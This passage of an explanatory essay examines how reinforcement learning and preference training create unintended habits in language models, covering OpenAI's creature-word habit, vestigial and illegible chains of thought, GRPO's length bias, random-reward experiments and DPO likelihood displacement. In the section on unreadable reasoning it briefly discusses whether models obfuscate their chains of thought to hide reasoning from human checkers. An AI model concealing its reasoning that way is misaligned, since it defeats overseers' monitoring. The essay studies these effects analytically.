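where $\eta$ is the step size. The product of the two gradients is positive when the weight changes that favour one answer also favour the other. Much of what makes "goblin" more likely after a Nerdy prompt also makes it more likely after a plain one. An equal shift in log-probability multiplies both rates by the same factor. For example, goblins might go from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 4 in 100, and from 1 in 10,000 plain answers to 4 in 10,000. That would fit OpenAI's finding of equal relative growth, though another reward with a slight liking for creatures on ordinary prompts could have contributed.

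Other experiments also show a style spreading beyond the setting in which a model learned it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions that another model had written in French. Within 100 steps, the share of French answers to unrelated English questions rose from 5.5% to over 90%. Training with a distinctive system prompt doesn't necessarily confine the style to that prompt either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models fine-tuned with a made-up word in the system prompt showed the trained style almost as strongly when the word was absent. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports something similar from reinforcement learning, where a model was writing software tools. Early in the run, code with helper functions tended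 to score well. By the sixth step, the model was writing elaborate helpers even when the tool failed because they left it without a function of the required name.

OpenAI describes a second route, through training data. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning. If those answers contain goblins, the next round of fine-tuning teaches goblins directly, the model produces more of them, and some of these go into the next dataset. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

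Copying alone would not make the habit grow. When a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own answers to the same prompts, the expected update is zero, for the same reason that a constant reward has no effect. For the loop to make goblins more common, someone must have kept the higher-scoring answers, or used answers written under the Nerdy prompt as examples for ordinary prompts. OpenAI doesn't say which happened. Copying can still pass the habit to a new model that never received the original reward.

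### The evidence for the goblin explanation

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

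The drop in March shows that the Nerdy setting was producing goblins, but it is not evidence about the reward, because the weights had not changed. To test the reward's effect, OpenAI would need to retrain from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward, keeping everything else the same, and it has published no such run. Even if goblins disappear from later models, outsiders won't be able to tell how much the reward and the data each contributed, because the company changed both together. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a forum post, treats the episode as confirmation that narrow optimisation pressure affects unrelated behaviour in the largest models. The episode is a good example of how that could happen, but it doesn't confirm the claim without the retraining run.

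Effect sizes are missing too. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature words went with a higher score, not a measure of how much higher. A gap of either 0.001 or 0.1 in every dataset would count as 100%. With $b = 0.05$, the smaller gap would raise the odds of a goblin by 2%, and the larger would multiply them by about seven. Without the gap and the strength of the penalty, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate whether the reward was large enough to account for the rise.

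The post also doesn't explain why the model was producing creature words that could be rewarded. The published parts of the Nerdy prompt include an instruction to use playful language but don't mention creatures. Some earlier stage must have made goblins a likely choice for a playful metaphor before the reward could act on them. The cause could have been fantasy fiction in the original training text, an earlier reward, or a chance preference that grew during a previous run. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, but it has not published an analysis of earlier checkpoints.

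## Patterns reinforced because they accompany success

Because the reward is usually one number for a whole answer, reinforcement learning makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely, whether or not the word helped. A model can therefore learn superstitions, habits that merely happened to accompany success. It learns them less easily than one might expect, because useless words also appear in answers that fail.

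### One score for every token

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update for a whole answer splits into a sum:

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$, including the prompt, and $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average. Credit assignment is how a training algorithm divides the reward for a whole output among its tokens. This rule gives every token the same $A$, so a decisive step in the reasoning gets no more credit than the preamble before it. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this holds for GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward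 with the group's average.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and four are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and usually divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a useless filler word appears in three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, its net credit is $3 - 1 = +2$, and the model will write it more often.

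### Why the credit averages to zero

The next group of eight could easily go the other way. If four of the eight answers contain the filler, four of the eight are right, and the filler has no effect on which ones are right, there is a 16 in 70 chance that three of the answers with filler are right and one is wrong. One right and three wrong is equally likely, and gives the filler a net credit of −2. The most likely result, at 36 in 70, is two of each, which gives no net credit.

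The same holds for any token. Let $s$ be the text so far, $Q(s,a)$ the expected reward if the next token is $a$, and $V(s)$ the average of $Q$ over the tokens the model might write next. The network computes each token's probability from a number called a logit. If every possible $s$ had its own logits, the expected change in the logit of $a$ each time the model reached $s$ would be

$$\eta\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr)$$

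The model picks its next token at random given $s$, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random. The difference between $Q$ and $V$ is therefore the token's causal effect on the reward, compared with what the model might have written instead. The quality of the reasoning earlier in the answer affects both terms equally. If a filler doesn't affect what follows, $Q$ equals $V$ and the expected credit is zero.

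This is consistent with the covariance result, which implies that anything accompanying a high reward becomes more common. Suppose the filler follows a good step half the time and a bad step a tenth of the time. If good and bad steps are equally common, 30% of answers contain the filler. Training that raises the share of good steps to 90% also raises the share of answers with the filler to 46%, which is selection *of* the filler. But the chance of the filler after a good step is still one half, and something other than the larger share of good steps would be needed to change it.

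### How a useless pattern can spread or survive

A useless habit may become common by chance, because a training run uses a finite number of samples. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* splits a token's update into the token's own contribution and the summed contributions of all the other tokens, which act as noise. According to this 2026 analysis, the noise can be much larger than the signal in a long answer. A useless habit therefore drifts at random, like a neutral gene in a small population, and can get stuck once nearly every answer contains the filler. Larger samples reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many answers.

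Shared weights can also spread a pattern beyond the contexts where it was rewarded, as probably happened with the goblins in OpenAI's models. Writing "wait" may be useful when it leads the model to check a calculation, but reinforcing it there can make it more common where no check follows.

A useless pattern may also survive because nothing removes it. If it was in the base model, or if it once helped and no longer does, training on average neither weakens nor strengthens it. Mishra and colleagues note that training on a prompt also stops once every answer to it gets the same reward. A model that has mastered a task will therefore keep whatever habits it had at that point.

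### Vestigial reasoning

Caleb Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) applies this idea to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Biddulph had expected reinforcement learning to make every token of this reasoning useful. He came to think that much of it is vestigial, left over from a point in training when it accompanied high reward.

His main evidence is a test that Andy Arditi ran for him. Arditi and his colleagues had trained a model to approve or reject loan applications and rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. When the model wrote out its reasoning as usual, its recommendation agreed with the rule 99.5% of the time. Arditi then forced the response to begin with the recommendation. Agreement fell to 73.6% under the original instructions, which asked for reasoning as well, and to 81.3% under instructions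 that asked only for a recommendation.

Biddulph concludes that the model could mostly do without its reasoning, and he attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The rise from 73.6% to 81.3% partly supports this, because it came from removing a mismatch between the instructions and the forced answer. An 18-point gap remains, and the loss of the reasoning may explain some of it. If the rule calls for approval half the time, guessing would score 50%, and the model keeps a little under two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when it answers immediately. Briefly training the model to answer immediately could show whether it recovers the rest.

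The loan experiments also suggest how the reasoning became vestigial. Under one hidden rule, the model had to approve applicants with a positive net income, and under another, those with a negative one. A base model that mentions a high income will generally approve the loan, which is right under the first rule and wrong under the second. Across rules like these, training tended to make the model mention the relevant attribute more often if such mentions had initially accompanied correct answers, and less often if they had accompanied wrong ones. Biddulph presents this as reinforcement by correlation. But mentioning income probably affected the decision early on, so training could have reinforced the mentions because they helped. They would have become useless only when the model learned to apply the rule without writing anything down.

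A commenter objected that most of this text would disappear in a model trained hard to keep its reasoning short, provided the test questions resembled those in training. In the formula for expected credit, a penalty of $c$ per extra token lowers $Q$ by $c$ for each filler token that has no other effect, so the average push is against filler instead of zero. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but he didn't recommend one because it could encourage the model to pack hidden meanings into fewer words. In the loan task, it might also remove the reasoning entirely, including the record of what the model used to consider, which he compares to fossils. His claim is therefore best read as a prediction about training with little pressure on length.

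### Testing the reasoning on 40 tasks

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect more systematically. They truncated each chain of thought after every token, had the model answer from what was left, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. A score of zero means the cuts made no difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answer. In 19 of the tasks, the reasoning mattered less after training, and in 18 the score ended below 0.1.

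They also trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and gave an outside reader little help in working it out, direct answers were about as accurate or better. Yu and colleagues suggest that such reasoning is either an explanation after the fact or an "incidental by-product" of training. But on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more important, as expected if the model earned the reward by writing out the steps.

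When Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that influenced the answer and that another model could follow, the reasoning improved on both counts and accuracy stayed the same, so useless reasoning was not necessary for a high score. Earlier training can also cause useless reasoning. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems that overlapped with a model's earlier training data. In about half of the cases, the answer was available from the start, and the reasoning was a justification added afterwards.

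### Unreadable chains of thought

The text in these experiments was mostly readable, even when it was useless. The harder dispute is over whether chains of thought that barely resemble language mean anything. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, has produced lines such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The answer matters to people who want to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

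*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) gives six explanations, which can overlap, and suggests what each would predict.

| Explanation | What the odd text would be | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New language | A more efficient way of working on the problem | Word frequencies follow the same law as in human languages, and removing the text does a lot of harm |
| Spandrels | Useless text that accompanied good reasoning | Removing it does little or no harm, and other tokens hardly depend on it |
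| Context refresh | Filler that gets the model out of a repetitive line of thought | It comes in long blocks, removing it does some harm, and models with tools produce less of it |
| Deliberate obfuscation | A way of hiding the reasoning from people | It is more common where people may be checking, and rarer in models trained only on maths |
| Natural drift | Random change that nothing holds back | Penalising it costs no performance |
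| Conflicting shards | Two learned habits interfering with each other | It appears on unusual questions and doesn't grow much over training |

The law in the first row is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, which relates how often a word occurs to its rank in a list of the most common words. 1a3orn finds obfuscation the least credible of the six. On ordinary science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as normal human text does. On alignment puzzles, where a human reader is more likely, it used the word 6,943 times as often, so the word was slightly rarer where o3 had more reason to hide something.

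According to the spandrel explanation, a model reasons well, accidentally repeats a word, and still gets the answer right. Training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning, so the model does it again. This explanation is incomplete, because training also reinforces correct answers that have equally good reasoning and no repetition, which makes repetition less likely. For repetition to increase, it must be overrepresented by chance among the sampled correct answers, or reinforcing other behavior must also strengthen it through shared weights.

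Meta's report on CWM, its model for writing code, describes something close to the unlucky sample. In a passage quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's post, Meta writes that gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines early in training, but can increase later when some successful answers happen to contain it. Meta saw this especially in software tasks with many steps. These tasks spread a single score over very many tokens, so each token's credit is particularly noisy.

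### Removing the unreadable parts

The new-language and spandrel explanations differ most clearly on what should happen when someone removes the odd text. Arun Jose tried this in a 2025 study that tested 14 models on difficult science questions. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote text that was hard or impossible to follow. Jose cut the reasoning of one of them, QwQ, at the point where it became illegible and made the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. But when he sampled 100 answers to each question, the readability of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right. If the illegible text were a superior private language, the unreadable attempts should have been right more often.

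The fall in accuracy does not prove that the unreadable words were useful, because the cut also removed any readable working that came after them. The model then had to answer from a chain of thought that broke off partway. It would rarely if ever have had to do this in training, and it may have done badly for that reason alone.

Even genuine filler can contribute something. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that the text is the only thing a model carries over from one token to the next, and that each extra token adds a small, fixed amount of computation whatever it says. To show that text can carry information without looking meaningful, they imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 when reading it back. The written numbers look wrong, but the program still gets the right result.

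Removing text is therefore more informative when it does no harm. The shortened chains in the experiment by Yu and colleagues were also unfamiliar, and where the answer stayed the same, the missing text can't have contributed much to it. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose favored an explanation somewhere between the new-language and spandrel ones. He thought the odd tokens were not part of the reasoning but might trigger useful computation in later steps. If so, removing them would do some harm, and if they began as accidents, they would be exaptations.

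The blogger nostalgebraist later found a more basic problem with the study. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and changed only the company that hosted it. The average illegibility score an AI grader gave R1's reasoning fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer from the new host scored above 5. R1 also answered more accurately. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, its error rate fell from 78% to 48%.

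So at least some of R1's gibberish probably came from a faulty installation, which is unrelated to training and not among the six explanations. Jose found this convincing and accepted that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He thought the choice of host affected the QwQ results less, though he wasn't confident.

### The cost of readable reasoning

If the odd text is only drift, developers should be able to penalise it without reducing performance. DeepSeek tried something similar with R1, adding a reward for the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Its paper reports a slight loss of performance. 1a3orn takes such a loss as a sign that drift isn't the whole explanation.

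That evidence is weak, however. DeepSeek added the extra reward to stop R1 from mixing languages, mainly English and Chinese, which bilingual people also do. The reward also adds noise to every token's credit, which could slow learning even if the choice of language didn't affect the reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that a reward for correct answers places no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, because changes to the reasoning that leave the answer the same don't affect the reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts does limit drift. They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and infer that developers will have to accept less readable reasoning to make further progress.

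This inference depends on how they define drift, which is as the KL divergence between human text and the model's whole output, including the answer. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time. A model writes exactly the reasoning that people write, but gets the answer wrong only with probability $\varepsilon$. Its drift is then at least

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{1-\varepsilon} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}$$

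which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. By this measure a model drifts just by making fewer mistakes than people do. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model reached right answers through reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the words would have changed their meaning. That is plausible for problems that people usually get wrong, but it doesn't establish a general cost to readable reasoning, and they have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

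Their experiments instead examine when drift occurs. They trained three small base models on school mathematics, using reinforcement learning in some runs and fine-tuning on worked solutions in others. To measure readability, they showed other models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

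Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, while the other two had to learn new behaviour. But the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in other ways. The drift was also mild. In one example, Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which could simply be a mistake.

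OpenAI found that some of the terms its much larger model o3 used in its reasoning also shifted in meaning during capabilities training, before any safety training. Such a shift could be part of a more efficient language or the result of random drift. Sullivan and Koller compared runs that differed only in their random seed. Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning had more trouble following one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned versions did, so the runs had apparently diverged. If one new way of writing were clearly best for the task, separate runs should have tended towards it. The runs could also have diverged because several new ways of writing worked equally well, but random drift explains the result without assuming that any of the changes helped.

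## Biases that the post-training algorithm adds

A bias in the update rule can push a model towards a trait even when the trait has no effect on the reward or lowers it. The push has a consistent direction, unlike chance, which can make a useless habit spread in one training run and fade in the next. Two widely used methods, GRPO and direct preference optimisation, have such biases. The best documented is GRPO's effect on answer length.

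### Dividing by length

For each group of $G$ answers to a prompt, GRPO adjusts the weights to increase

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\bigl(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage, after division by the group's standard deviation. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. On the first step this ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so each token of answer $i$ gets a weight proportional to $A_i/|y_i|$.

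GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length in tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token answer and 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages the longer answer's tokens much less. Among right answers, the same division gives more credit to each token of a short answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, concluded that GRPO favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and reports that training on wrong answers contributes significantly to the effect.

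If length had nothing to do with correctness, the two tendencies would at first cancel, leaving the average length unchanged. But suppose a model has three equally likely answers to a question: a wrong one of 100 tokens, where it gives up early, a right one of 300, and a wrong one of 1,000, where it rambles. In idealised training, with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the reward alone would make both wrong answers less likely by the same proportion, and the average length would fall. GRPO divides each advantage by the answer's length, which gives −0.0033, +0.0022 and −0.0003 if we leave out the standard deviation. The average of these is about −0.0005, and answers with a value above that become more likely. The rambling wrong answer therefore becomes slightly more likely, and the average length rises.

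The same division by length can also make answers shorter. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) concerns a vision model whose answers list the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have a positive advantage. The paper argues that the division gave the tokens in those lists extra credit and pushed the model to report fewer objects.

Liu and colleagues found the division by length in the code for PPO, an older algorithm, in all five open-source libraries they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where programs pack text into fixed-length blocks. Dividing by a constant length does no harm. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the division changes what the model learns.

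### The corrected rule

Liu and colleagues proposed a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and leaves out the standard deviation. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Answers grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On test questions, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy.

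This comparison is good evidence that part of the lengthening came from the algorithm, because both runs used the same reward. The algorithm was not the only cause, since answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO. Many people had read growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reason, especially when it began to write "wait" and check its own work. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, already wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

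The correction seems to matter less for accuracy than for length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with standard GRPO on a one-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, a difference no bigger than the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs. A test this short can't rule out a larger effect later.

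Dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO also removes, changes how much each question counts. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the groups are very large, GRPO gives an improvement on that question a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. If these medium and very hard questions were equally common, GRPO could therefore reinforce a habit that raises accuracy by one percentage point on the very hard ones and lowers it by three on the medium ones, even though overall accuracy falls. The distortion is weaker in practice, where groups are smaller. With groups of eight, about 92% of the groups at $p = 0.01$ contain no right answer and produce no update, so the hard question counts only about 1.4 times as much as the medium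 one.

### Whether the correction is unbiased

Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO unbiased, meaning that its expected update follows the gradient of the expected reward, but answer length can still affect the update. Dr. GRPO gives two tokens with the same advantage the same weight, so an answer of 1,000 tokens contributes ten times as many terms to the update as one of 100. GRPO gives the two answers the same total weight, so each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one. No rule can equalise both the weight of each token and the weight of each answer when the answers differ in length.

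*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) cites a study in which Ding and colleagues examine whether a correct gradient and length neutrality are compatible for different classes of policy. The conflict between the two ways of weighting doesn't invalidate the result of Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which wrong answers became shorter.

Schwab asks instead whether dividing by length can make a model worse at its task. His calculations concern a related rule that samples one answer per request and compares its reward with the average over many requests. Suppose a model fails in 100 steps 10% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time. The division gives the quick success so much credit that its probability grows mainly at the expense of the slow success. The update lowers the adjustable numbers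 for both the failure and the slow success, but lowers the slow success's number more. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the failure becomes more likely.

This reversal needs quite extreme conditions. In the example, the quick success has to be about 33 times shorter than the other outcomes. The reversal also depends on how the training program measures the size of a step. The example uses the ordinary gradient, which measures changes in the model's parameters. The natural gradient measures changes in the probabilities instead. Schwab proves that the reversal can't happen with the natural gradient if the model controls the probability of every outcome separately and each outcome always counts as a success or always as a failure. When the outcomes share parameters, as in a real network, the reversal can happen even with the natural gradient. In another of Schwab's examples, the rule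 that divides by length loses reward at first but later overtakes the rule that doesn't.

### Rewards assigned at random

Both the reward and the algorithm affect the length of a model's answers. Researchers can study the algorithm alone by setting each answer's reward with a coin toss, which removes the information from the reward.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with different kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers, 24.1 for rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label, and 13.8 for rewarding only the right format. A co-author's blog post on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives earlier figures of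 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for rewarding correct answers.

Training on spurious rewards also made the model use more of what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, in which it writes out a program and predicts its output without running it. The share of solutions that used code reasoning rose from about 65% to over 90%. These solutions tended to be more accurate in Qwen, so using more of them raised its score. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

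A random reward doesn't favor any trait, so these runs come close to isolating the reward's contribution from everything else in training. Taken at face value, the information in the true reward accounts for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points. Code reasoning is useful, but rewarding correct answers isn't needed to explain its growth. An engineer who had trained only with the true reward would probably have concluded that the reward taught the model to reason in code.

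The result is puzzling because the expected update should be zero. The coin flip doesn't depend on the answer, so an answer's average advantage is zero, and dividing by its length still gives zero. Single runs can still drift by chance. If pure drift acted on a habit that started at 65%, the average over many runs would stay at 65%, but up to 72% of the runs could reach 90% at some point. A large rise in one run is therefore weak evidence of a bias, and a rise in the average over many runs is much stronger evidence.

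### Clipping

The clip function is one possible source of bias. A training program usually takes several steps on the same batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above $1+\varepsilon$ times its value before those steps. This gives likely tokens much more room to grow in absolute terms. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 80% can rise to 96%, while one that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* concludes that this can amplify habits a model already strongly prefers, such as Qwen's code reasoning. The paper's first version left the mechanism as an open question.

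Interconnects reports that runs without clipping supported this explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provide further evidence from training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the reward's gradient more closely, left the model's performance flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, with GRPO improving the model with one random seed and making it worse with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO came to favour whichever had been more likely at the start, while the plain gradient method did not. The toy result supports a bias towards existing preferences, but the differing GRPO results on the Qwen model show that following such a bias doesn't guarantee a higher score.

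Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that clipping has an effect but dispute that it explains the gains. They derive a limit on how much clipping changes the update under random rewards and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping instead lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over different outputs. Lower entropy can make a model more or less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, always giving the more likely answer raises its accuracy to 100%. If the percentages are reversed, the same change lowers its accuracy to zero.

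### Leaked test questions and model strength

A second explanation is contamination, where the model's earlier training data included the test questions or something close to them. Random rewards might then only make the model recite memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed this after finding substantial contamination of MATH-500 in Qwen's mathematics models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the network and describes a switch from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and the model could have solved some of these questions because it used code reasoning more often.

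According to Interconnects, Qwen kept its accuracy when researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions. The post takes this to mean that Qwen trained on near-copies of the test questions with different numbers. If so, Qwen would have learned to solve those kinds of question rather than just memorising the answers, but MATH-500 would still be a poor test of its general ability.

Chen and colleagues suggest a third explanation, based on the model's strength. Random rewards do damage when they reinforce a wrong answer or discourage a right one. A strong model writes fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced, so it suffers less damage and is more likely to improve. Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which is evidence against an explanation that applies only to contaminated Qwen models. But their explanation accounts only for the reduced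 damage and doesn't identify the source of the gains.

### Identical answers and identical rewards

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of a model's answers could explain the difference. The researchers used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems, and the researchers gave the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times for each combination. Within each set, both checkpoints received the same answers and rewards.

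| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from each set than the earlier one. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by coin flip, so that number can't explain the difference. Leaked test questions are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers generated the problems synthetically.

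One run produced most of the average gain in the second row. It rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which adds about 4.2 points to the average across 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. The last row is stronger evidence, because the average gain there stays near 12 points even without the best run. Results also varied in ordinary training, where each checkpoint writes new answers as it learns. Over twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints.

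Choosing the best run also adds information that the random rewards lacked. A developer who trains 16 models on random rewards and keeps the one with the highest score has used the correct answers to choose it. The developer is selecting among runs, much as natural selection acts on a population.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy, again on random rewards. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the instruction was also replaced with random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. So the model could improve without real questions or informative rewards, but only when the prompt brought out its mathematical habits.

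Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards reveal abilities a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. They allow that the mechanism may be superficial, such as the model getting better at producing answers it could already find. Either way, random rewards supply no direction for the change, so it must come from the starting model, the prompt and the update rule. Code reasoning fits this explanation because it was already Qwen's usual method. Its growth under random rewards therefore reveals more about Qwen's earlier training than about the rewards.

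The reward can still matter. When the earlier OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on its own answers, it gained an average of 4.3 points with random rewards and 79.5 points with true ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, also lists a study of code generation in which models learned nothing when the rewards contained no information. In another study it cites, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. The model learned nothing when the rewards were flipped on half of the questions.

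### When preference training lowers the preferred answer

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(b\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

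The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. It can therefore fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in the training data.

Displacement happens because both answers depend on the same weights. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, so the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

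$$g^+ \cdot (g^+ - g^-) = \|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

If $\|g^+\|^2 = 4$, $\|g^-\|^2 = 9$ and $g^+ \cdot g^- = 5$, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by one unit and the rejected answer's by four. The gap widens by three, so the loss decreases.

Razin and colleagues give a simple example in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes". A toy model with coordinates for negation and bluntness shows how this can happen. "No" is at $(1, 1)$, "Never" at $(2, 0)$ and "Yes" at $(-1, 1)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of their difference, $(-1, 1)$. Each word's score changes by the dot product of its coordinates with that direction, which is 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". Because the two negative words largely share a meaning, subtracting one from the other removes what they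 have in common and leaves a push towards the opposite answer. In this toy model, "No" itself becomes less likely if "Yes" started out more likely than "Never".

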